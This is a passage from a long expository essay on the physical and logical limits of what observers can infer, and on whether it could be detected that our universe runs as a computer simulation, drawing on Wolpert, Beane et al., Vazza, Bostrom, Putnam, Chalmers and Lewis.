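In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) looked for limits that would hold whatever the laws of physics were. Wolpert (2017) gives a simpler version in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*. He starts with the set U of all histories of the universe that are consistent with its laws. An inference device consists of two functions on U, X and Y. In a history u, X(u) is the device's setup, including the question it has to answer, and Y(u) is its conclusion, 1 for yes and −1 for no.

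Let Γ be some quantity with at least two possible values, such as the weather at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that in all histories with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 otherwise.

Under this definition, the device doesn't have to reason or understand the question, and a correct answer counts even if the device reaches it by accident. The definition also covers observing, predicting, remembering and controlling.

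Wolpert's first theorem is that for any device there is a quantity it does not infer. To prove it, he takes Γ to be the device's own conclusion Y. To infer Γ, the device would have to answer correctly, among other questions, whether its conclusion is "no". Answering "yes" makes its conclusion "yes", and answering "no" makes it "no", so either answer is wrong. In symbols, some setup would have to make Y equal to −Y. This is a diagonal argument, in which the question is constructed so that the correct answer is always the opposite of the one the device gives. Turing used the same kind of argument to show that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop.

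Neither more computing power nor a simpler universe helps, since the proof works even if there are only finitely many histories. Wolpert points out that the device can't be sure of success even if it answers after the event, or if its input includes the correct answer. He concludes that Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to claim that an intellect with complete knowledge of the present could predict everything. The sense is limited because the question that defeats the device is about its own answer, and a second device might answer it easily.

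The second theorem is that two devices can't infer each other if they can be set up independently, meaning that any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other. Wolpert illustrates this with Bob and Alice. Someone asks Bob whether Alice will be thinking "yes" at a certain time, and asks Alice whether Bob will not be thinking "yes" at that time. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. Therefore, at most one device in any group of independent devices can infer all the others.

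### Complete states and general designs

None of these theorems shows that an observer can't discover the laws of its universe. Gonda and colleagues assume that the observer already knows them, along with the details of the interaction and the possible ready states. They call this non-empirical knowledge. Without it, the observer would have a pointer at 3 but wouldn't know that this reading represented the position of anything, so it would first need a bridge hypothesis.

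An observer in the toy universe could confirm the law that restricts it. Suppose it measures an object's momentum, then its position, then its momentum again, using a fresh pointer each time. The momentum readings might be 7 and 5. It then uses a fourth pointer to measure the momentum of the pointer that recorded the position, and gets 2. Over many repetitions with different numbers, the second momentum reading always equals the first minus the position pointer's momentum. The observer still can't work out the object's complete original state, because the first measurement changed the object's position by an unknown amount. But it can learn exactly how the disturbance works, because the same law holds in every run even though the object's state varies.

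The observer would still need to assume that its pointers started at zero, and some facts would remain a matter of labelling. For example, it couldn't tell from its readings whether its pointers displayed position or momentum, because replacing every position with the corresponding momentum, and every momentum with minus the position, leaves all the brackets unchanged.

The same distinction applies to a program that studies its own computer. It can't store a complete description of the machine's present state, since its records are part of that state. But a memory chip consists of billions of copies of a few components, so a description of its design can be far shorter than a list of its contents. A program can print its own source code by storing a template of the code and using it twice. When researchers recovered the rules of Intel's caches, every probe changed the contents, but they could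 reset a cache to the same starting state and try again. Similarly, an experiment on Moore's four-state machine may destroy the evidence of its starting state but doesn't alter its wiring.

Wolpert's theorems also don't rule out learning the laws of physics. His set U contains only histories that obey the actual laws, so "Which laws are true?" has the same answer in all of them and doesn't count as a quantity to infer. Even if U also included histories with different laws, the first theorem would guarantee only that the device fails to infer something, such as its own conclusion. The device could still be right about the laws every time, unless U included worlds where the facts depend on the device's answer. A host could create such a world for a program by waiting until the program named its processor and then moving the program to a different one.

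Limits on what observers can learn about a system's state can still limit what they can learn about the physics beneath it. Toy observers that can read only their positions, and know only half of their pointers' starting state, can never learn more than half of an object's properties at once. They might therefore wonder whether the other half has definite values. Gonda and colleagues note that in some versions of the toy universe, including the one with three-valued positions, these restrictions reproduce stabiliser quantum mechanics, a part of quantum theory that includes entanglement. If the unknown momenta are evenly spread, the observers' records would fit that theory as well as they fit classical particles, so the observers could not tell from any regularity in those records which theory described their world.

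Physicists in our universe have more evidence to work with, because full quantum theory makes predictions that the toy universe can't match. The toy universe's particles always have definite properties, so two separated boxes made from them couldn't beat the classical limit in the CHSH game the way the superconducting circuits in Zurich did. Hidden positions and momenta like the toy universe's can't explain the circuits' score unless the circuits communicated or had information about the questions in advance.

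## Whether we could tell that our universe runs on a computer

Physicists are in much the same position as a program studying its own machine, except that they don't know whether there is a machine. Some have looked for traces of a computer in their measurements, much as other researchers found traces of adding circuits in rounding errors.

### Space as a grid of points

Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, started from simulations that physicists already run. To calculate how the strong nuclear force holds protons and neutrons together, a computer stores the values of the relevant fields only at the corners of a grid of tiny cubes. The grids they describe were a few femtometres wide (a femtometre, 10⁻¹⁵ metres, is about the size of a proton), with points 0.045 to 0.18 femtometres apart. The computation required grows roughly as L⁵/b⁶,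 where L is the width and b the spacing, so halving the spacing multiplies it by 64. They extrapolated the growth of these simulations to grids as wide as a cell or a person, and asked what we would observe if our whole universe were simulated on such a grid.

A grid limits energy. In quantum mechanics a particle with more momentum has a shorter wavelength, and a grid can't represent a wave shorter than two of its spacings. For a massless particle with momentum components k₁, k₂ and k₃ along the three edges of the cubes, the energy E satisfies

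sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2),

in units where the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant are 1. If b is very small, this becomes the ordinary rule E² = k₁² + k₂² + k₃², which is the same in every direction. At high momentum the directions differ. A particle moving along an edge uses only one of the three terms, and since no sine exceeds 1, its energy can't exceed 1.76/b. A particle moving along the diagonal of a cube uses all three and can reach 2.63/b.

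Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, provide the most sensitive test because they have the highest energies anyone has measured. Physicists already expect a limit, called the GZK cutoff, on the energy of protons that have travelled a long way. Above about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), protons collide with the faint radiation left over from the early universe and lose energy. Beane and colleagues give a higher value for the cutoff, 6 × 10²⁰ electronvolts. They conclude that 1/b must be at least about 10¹¹ GeV, or 10²⁰ electronvolts, so neighbouring points are at most about 10⁻¹² femtometres apart. Their bound is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it lies between the two cutoff values.

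A single cosmic ray gives nearly the same limit. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025) reports that the most energetic one on record, detected in 1991, had an energy of about 3 × 10²⁰ electronvolts. If that particle obeyed the formula above, 1/b must be at least 1.1 to 1.7 × 10¹¹ GeV, depending on the direction the particle was travelling.

If the spacing were close to this limit, the arrival directions of the most energetic cosmic rays would show the symmetry of a cube. If it were much smaller, the GZK cutoff would limit the protons' energy to well below the maximum set by the grid, and the pattern would disappear. The test could therefore detect a grid with spacing near the limit, but it can't rule out a much finer one. The limit is about a hundred million times the Planck length (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres), the scale at which physicists expect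 current theories of space to fail, so a grid could be far too fine for the test to detect and still be coarser than that scale.

### How a different simulator would escape

Beane and colleagues assumed that the simulators used a rigid cubic grid and the known method of putting particles on it that needs the least computation. That method also slightly changes the magnetism of electrons and muons (heavier relatives of the electron). They calculated that if the grid caused all of the mismatch at the time between theory and experiment for the muon's magnetism, 1/b, the inverse of the grid spacing, would be about 3.6 × 10⁷ GeV. Two ways of measuring the strength of electromagnetism agreed closely enough that 1/b would have to be at least 4 × 10⁸ GeV. But physicists routinely add a correction that cancels the largest grid errors, and Beane and colleagues think that only the very earliest universe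 simulations would lack it. With the correction, both bounds become much weaker.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects that superintelligent simulators would have little reason to use such a crude technique. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he says that the improved methods remove this kind of artefact. This is slightly overstated, because Beane and colleagues make an exception for the cap on energy, which remains after the usual correction. Bostrom's stronger objection is that a uniform grid across the whole universe would use nearly all its computing power on empty space, and there would be no grid pattern to find if the simulators didn't store a grid.

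The bound also assumes that protons follow the same formula as elementary particles, although protons are made of smaller particles, and that gravity and the weak nuclear force can be put on a grid, which nobody knew how to do in 2012. A grid of another shape would probably leave a different pattern.

A cubic pattern would not prove that our universe runs on a computer either. Beane and colleagues mention that a field with a preferred direction could also make physics differ between directions. If physicists did establish that space was a grid, they would have detected a layer beneath apparently continuous space and identified part of its structure, but that layer might simply be what space is like, with no computer running it.

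### Why deep layers fade from view

Except at the highest energies, even a grid at the limit would be nearly undetectable. For small momenta, the formula implies that particles travelling along an edge and along a diagonal differ in energy by a fraction of about (bk)²/36. At 10,000 GeV, roughly the energy of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the difference is three parts in 10¹⁶. The effect is even smaller in a hydrogen atom, where Beane and colleagues estimate that a grid a thousand times coarser than their limit would shift the energy levels by about 10⁻²⁶ electronvolts, far too little to observe.

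Effective field theory explains why this happens with deep layers in general. It describes physics up to some energy and represents everything heavier by small corrections. If M is the energy at which a deeper layer becomes directly visible, an experiment at a lower energy E typically measures

known prediction × [1 + c₁(E/M) + c₂(E/M)² + …],

where the c's are usually numbers of ordinary size and symmetries often make c₁ zero. A particle of mass M can't emerge from a collision that has too little energy to create it. It can still contribute briefly, as quantum theory allows, but the contribution shrinks as M grows.

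For the LHC and the Planck scale, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV, E/M is 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ and its square is 7 × 10⁻³¹. A count of N random events typically fluctuates by √N, so detecting a fractional change ε takes around 1/ε² events. If the change is about E/M, that means 1.4 × 10³⁰ collisions, which would take 46 trillion years at a billion a second. If the change is about (E/M)², the number rises to 2 × 10⁶⁰.

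Heavy particles can have a larger effect on the constants of the upper layer, such as the electron's charge. But physicists measure those constants rather than calculating them from something deeper, so they can't tell which part of the value came from the layer below.

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) measures how coarse observation erases this kind of information. It uses Fisher information, which expresses how much the probabilities of the data change when a model's parameters change slightly. A combination of parameters with a hundredth of another's Fisher information takes a hundred times as much data to measure equally well.

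In one model, particles on a line either stay where they are at each step or jump up to three places left or right, which gives seven rates to determine. An observer who looks after one step can measure all seven equally well. After many steps, the observer can still easily measure whether the number of particles is growing and whether they are drifting in one direction. The speed at which they spread is the next easiest to measure, and finer details of the jumps become steadily harder to recover.

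Two invented rules show how severe the loss can be:

| Move at each step | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Two places left | 0% | 5% |
| One place left | 25% | 5% |
| None | 50% | 80% |
| One place right | 25% | 5% |
| Two places right | 0% | 5% |

The average squared jump is 0.5 under both rules, so particles spread equally fast. After one step, a hundred particles are enough to distinguish the rules, because about 50 stay put under A and about 80 under B. After 10,000 steps, both rules produce almost the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 71 places. The curves differ only slightly in their tails, and an observer would need about a billion particles to detect the difference reliably. Doubling the number of steps would quadruple the number of particles needed.

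Enough data would distinguish these rules, so they aren't behaviourally equivalent, but an observer who can't look after a single step may never have enough. Similarly, Machta and colleagues point out that nobody could work out the angle between a water molecule's bonds from the rate at which particles diffuse. *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014) adds that the distance between two sets of parameters has no natural measure until someone specifies the observations, so being small doesn't by itself hide a parameter from every possible experiment.

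Some microscopic parameters can still be measured after much of the detail is lost. Machta and colleagues also studied a model magnet with 13 parameters, a grid of 64 by 64 atoms that each point up or down. They repeatedly discarded half of the remaining atoms from the record and calculated how well the parameters could be inferred from the rest. At the critical temperature, where patches of aligned atoms form at every size, two combinations of parameters, corresponding to the temperature and an outside magnetic field, stayed almost as easy to measure as before, while the others became much harder to measure.

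### Waiting for a proton to decay

An experiment can detect a much deeper layer if that layer causes something the known laws forbid, because no large ordinary effect then hides the tiny correction. For example, in one kind of radioactivity, a neutron turns into a proton, which neither electromagnetism nor the strong force can cause. The cause is the W boson, a particle about 86 times as heavy as a proton. Physicists observed such decays in the 1890s but didn't produce a W boson until the 1980s. The decay rate had given them only the ratio of the strength of the W's interaction to the square of its mass, so they needed further theory to predict the mass.

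Proton decay could reveal a much deeper layer. The Standard Model, the current theory of particles, gives an isolated proton no practical way to decay. Many proposed deeper theories do, through a particle of enormous mass M. The proton's lifetime would then be roughly

M⁴/m⁵,

where m is the proton's own mass, 0.94 GeV. Making M ten times larger makes the lifetime ten thousand times longer, but experimenters can compensate by watching more protons.

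Super-Kamiokande, a detector in a Japanese mine, is designed to detect the flashes of light that a decay would produce in a tank of very pure water. The tank's central 22,500 tonnes contain about 7.5 × 10³³ protons, so a lifetime of 10³⁴ years would mean about three decays every four years. In 2020 the team reported no evidence of such decays. For decay into a positron and a neutral pion, the mode that many theories favour, this put the lifetime above 2.4 × 10³⁴ years with 90 per cent confidence. The formula then gives a lower limit on M of about 3 × 10¹⁶ GeV. In typical theories the new particle interacts more weakly and the limit is nearer 5 × 10¹⁵ GeV, which is still hundreds of billions of times the energy of an LHC collision.

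The absence of decays doesn't show that M is this large, since the deeper laws may forbid proton decay too. If a proton did decay, the decay rate would again give a ratio of strength to mass, and the particles produced would give some evidence about the new layer's structure.

The equivalent for a simulated universe would be a glitch, such as a particle that vanished because of a fault in the host's memory. Physicists would have trouble recognising one, because they would treat a regular glitch as a new law and blame a single one on the detector. Bostrom is sceptical of people who claim to have seen glitches, because hallucination and misremembering explain such reports better even if we are in a simulation. He adds that the simulators could edit the memory of anyone who noticed a real one.

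### The cost of computing a world

The best-known argument for taking simulation seriously doesn't depend on finding any trace of the computer. Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: humanity is very likely to die out before it can run detailed simulations of people like its ancestors, civilisations that can run them almost never do, or we are almost certainly in one. If the first two are false, simulated people would far outnumber unsimulated people, and nobody could tell from experience which group they belonged to. He gives the third possibility a "substantial probability" but not a number.

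This argument relies on estimates of how much computing the laws of physics allow. If we are simulated, those estimates might apply only to our simulated physics. Bostrom replies that the third possibility would then be true anyway, and that if we aren't simulated, the estimates stand. This reply defends the claim that at least one of the three possibilities is true, but it gives almost no information about the host's universe, except that simulations are possible there and that someone has run one.

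Vazza, an astrophysicist, argues that no universe with our physics could pay for the simulation. He first calculates the most information that a region of space can contain, using a bound from the physics of black holes. He then applies the rule that erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, and assumes a computer as cold as the background radiation of space:

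| What the host simulates | Information | Energy to encode it once |
|---|---|---|
| Visible universe, down to the Planck length | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules |
| Earth, down to the Planck length | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits | 2.6 × 10⁵² joules |
| Earth, down to 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4.3 × 10²⁸ joules |

The first case would need about 3 × 10³⁰ times the energy in the visible universe. The second would require converting the entire mass of a large star cluster to energy. The third would need only as much energy as the Sun emits in about two minutes. Vazza chose the third case's resolution because detectors have recorded neutrinos with energies of around 10¹⁷ electronvolts, and neutrinos can cross the whole planet, so a coarser simulation would get them wrong.

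His objection to the third case is time. The fastest computer that physics allows is a black hole, which here could perform between 8 × 10¹⁵ and 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per bit each second. Following the neutrinos takes about 2.4 × 10³¹ steps per simulated second. One second of our time would therefore take the host between 1.3 million and 100 million years. (Vazza gives 14 million for the lower figure, apparently a slip in converting seconds to years.)

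This delay gives people inside the simulation no evidence, since what happens in a deterministic program doesn't depend on how fast its host runs. The delay matters only for guessing whether anyone would run such a simulation, and therefore how many simulated people Bostrom should expect. It also depends heavily on the time step. Vazza considers a simulation with steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured directly. By his figures, a simulated second would then take between 40 seconds and about three hours, though running it in real time would still take about as much power as a quasar emits.

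Bostrom replies that Vazza calculated the requirements for the wrong kind of simulation. The host need only make the world look real to its inhabitants, and it can fill in details when somebody looks. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* compares this to a video game, in which a car can crash into a wall that has no molecules. It also cites an estimate that people process only about 10 bits a second in their behaviour. That figure is a weak guide to the computing power required, because it doesn't include the computation needed to simulate the brain that produces the behaviour.

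Filling in details on demand must sometimes take a lot of computation. Bostrom's original paper made an exception for systems, such as computers, that people design to exploit unobserved microscopic events in ways they can check. When people run a long calculation and verify the result, the host can't make up a plausible answer and generally has to do the work. If people built a large quantum computer and used it to factor huge numbers, the host would face work that currently seems infeasible, unless it had quantum computers of its own. Bostrom raises the possibility of a quantum host in response to reports that a 2017 paper by Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin, about quantum systems that are hard to simulate classically, had disproved the simulation hypothesis. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson likewise concluded in *Because you asked* that nobody had falsified the hypothesis and that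 it remained unfalsifiable.

Vazza concedes that his argument doesn't cover a host universe with different physics. He generated a million imaginary universes in which six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, varied over 40 orders of magnitude. Some of them could run the low-resolution Earth in real time with modest resources. If the host's laws were entirely different, he thinks we could say nothing about it. He compares us to conscious characters in *Pac-Man*, who might discover that their world was grainy but would never guess that ours had gravity or a third dimension. His calculation therefore counts against a host that has our physics and computes the whole planet in detail, but not against the less demanding simulations that Bostrom has in mind.

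### Truths that no program can prove

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that simulating our universe is logically impossible. They treat the final theory of physics as a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving consequences. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues suggest that these unprovable truths include facts about the world, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They conclude that reality must include a non-algorithmic layer that determines these truths, and that no simulation could reproduce this layer because a simulation is an algorithm.

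Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that a computer can run a process without proving everything about it. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. No program can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, but a laptop can calculate the next generation of any finite pattern. Unprovable facts about the universe's future would prevent a simulation only if the step from one moment to the next depended on them.

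This reply seems decisive. Faizal and colleagues cite several physical questions that no algorithm can answer in general, such as whether a system of many particles will reach thermal equilibrium. But these results only rule out a single procedure that works for every system. They don't show that any particular system does something uncomputable. Faizal and colleagues add the non-algorithmic layer to their description of physics themselves, and it is impossible to simulate by definition. No experiment could confirm that the layer exists, because a program could produce any finite list of measurements, if only by storing the list and printing it.

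In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) examines the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a sufficiently large computer could calculate in advance anything we can measure. If the thesis holds in our universe, which Wolpert doesn't assume, no experiment can rule out that a program is producing all our measurements.

He also proves that a universe could simulate itself if it satisfied the thesis and contained a computer able to run any program. The proof uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees that a program can work with its own code. The simulated universe would contain a copy of the computer, which would simulate the universe again, and so on. Each simulation would lag behind the universe that ran it. He thinks it would be meaningless to ask which of the people in these copies were the real ones.

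Wolpert then uses Rice's theorem (roughly, that no program can inspect every other program and correctly decide whether its behaviour has a given property) to show that many general questions about simulation are undecidable. *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) conjectures that proving we are in a simulation is undecidable too. But someone could still learn the answer in a particular case without a general method. Bostrom points out that the simulators could open a window in front of us with a message telling us we live in a simulation. The message wouldn't be a mathematical proof, but if it also correctly predicted the next day's earthquakes, most people would find it hard to explain in any other way.

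### What would remain unknown

If the simulators leave no trace and send no messages, a universe with our physics and a computer that imitates it perfectly behave the same for everyone inside. Scientific American's *Stop Asking If the Universe Is a Computer Simulation* concludes that whether we live in a simulation isn't a scientific question. Philosophers disagree about whether there is still something we would fail to know.

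Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that one version of the worry refutes itself. He imagined brains that had always lived in a vat, connected to a computer that supplied all their experiences. A word refers to something partly because of a causal connection with it, and these brains have never had the usual connection with vats. Their word "vat" refers, if to anything, to whatever in the computer produces their experiences of vats. When such a brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", the thought is false, because the brain isn't inside that part of the computer. The sentence is also false for people with ordinary bodies, so it is false in both situations.

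The argument doesn't apply to someone whose brain was put in a vat last week, because that person's words keep their old meanings. It also works less well for computers than for vats. We can define a computer abstractly, by how its states follow one another, and a simulated person could learn this definition from simulated machines. Their word "computer" would then also apply to the host's machine, so their sentence "a computer runs my universe" would be true.

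David Chalmers accepts that we might be in a simulation but denies that this would make the world an illusion. In *Reality+* (2022) he argues that tables, trees and planets would still exist and would ultimately consist of bits. We already believe that tables consist of atoms and atoms of smaller particles, so on this view the simulation hypothesis adds another layer underneath. Most ordinary beliefs would still be true, because someone can believe there is a table in the kitchen without believing anything about what tables are ultimately made of.

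How well this works depends on the simulation. If the host tracks every particle, as in Vazza's first two cases, something in the computer corresponds to the table at all times. If it fills in details only when someone observes them, there may be nothing in the kitchen while everybody is out, and never anything at the centre of the Earth. Many beliefs about unobserved things would then be false. Simulations that save computation this way are the best answer to Vazza's argument, but they are therefore also the hardest to reconcile with Chalmers's view.

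Rae Langton and David Lewis identify a kind of ignorance that would remain even if we knew there was no computer. In *Kantian Humility* (1998), Langton interprets Immanuel Kant as saying that we learn about things only through their effects on us, and that these effects don't reveal what the things are like in themselves. Lewis reached a similar conclusion in *Ramseyan Humility* (2009) without relying on Kant. Physics describes charge and mass by what they do. For example, particles with like charges repel each other. Lewis supposes that some underlying property fills each of these roles. If the two properties had swapped roles, every experiment would have the same result, so we can't find out by experiment which property fills which role.

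This resembles the choice between the copper and the silver coin, except that opening the box would show which metal the coin was. The simulators could look at their own hardware, but they would still know silicon, or whatever they used, only by what it did. Their physics would leave them as ignorant of its intrinsic nature as ours leaves us.

Opponents of Lewis deny that there is anything left to know. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that a property is nothing more than its causal role. If so, exchanging the roles of charge and mass would only exchange their names, just as swapping the labels on two states in Moore's table doesn't change the machine. This view removes the ignorance, but it means that everything is defined by its relations to other things.

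The mathematician Max Newman had already found a difficulty with such a view in 1928, replying to Bertrand Russell's claim that science reveals only the structure of the external world. Suppose all we know about a hidden mechanism is that it has four parts, connected in a circle by some relation. An apple, a teapot, the Moon and Mount Everest meet this description. In logic, a relation can be any set of pairs, so we can pair the apple with the teapot, the teapot with the Moon, the Moon with Everest and Everest with the apple. We could do the same with any four things, so the claim that some relation has this structure tells us only that there are at least four things. Russell admitted that he hadn't meant to say anything so trivial.

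The natural response is to require a causal relation. In the box with the four-state counter, pressing button 1 makes each state change to the next, whereas pressing a button doesn't turn an apple into a teapot. This gives the claim content again, but it requires us to know something beyond structure, namely what it is for one thing to cause another. We may know this from our own experience of pressing buttons and seeing lamps come on.

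The simulation hypothesis needs the same restriction. Putnam later argued that if an object ran a program whenever its successive states could be matched with the program's, a rock would run every program. Our universe would then run on every large enough rock, and the hypothesis would be trivially true. Chalmers replied that the object's states must also cause one another in the right way, and must include the steps the program would have taken if its input had been different. On his account, the hypothesis is a claim about causes in the host, and it could be false even if it fitted every observation we ever made.
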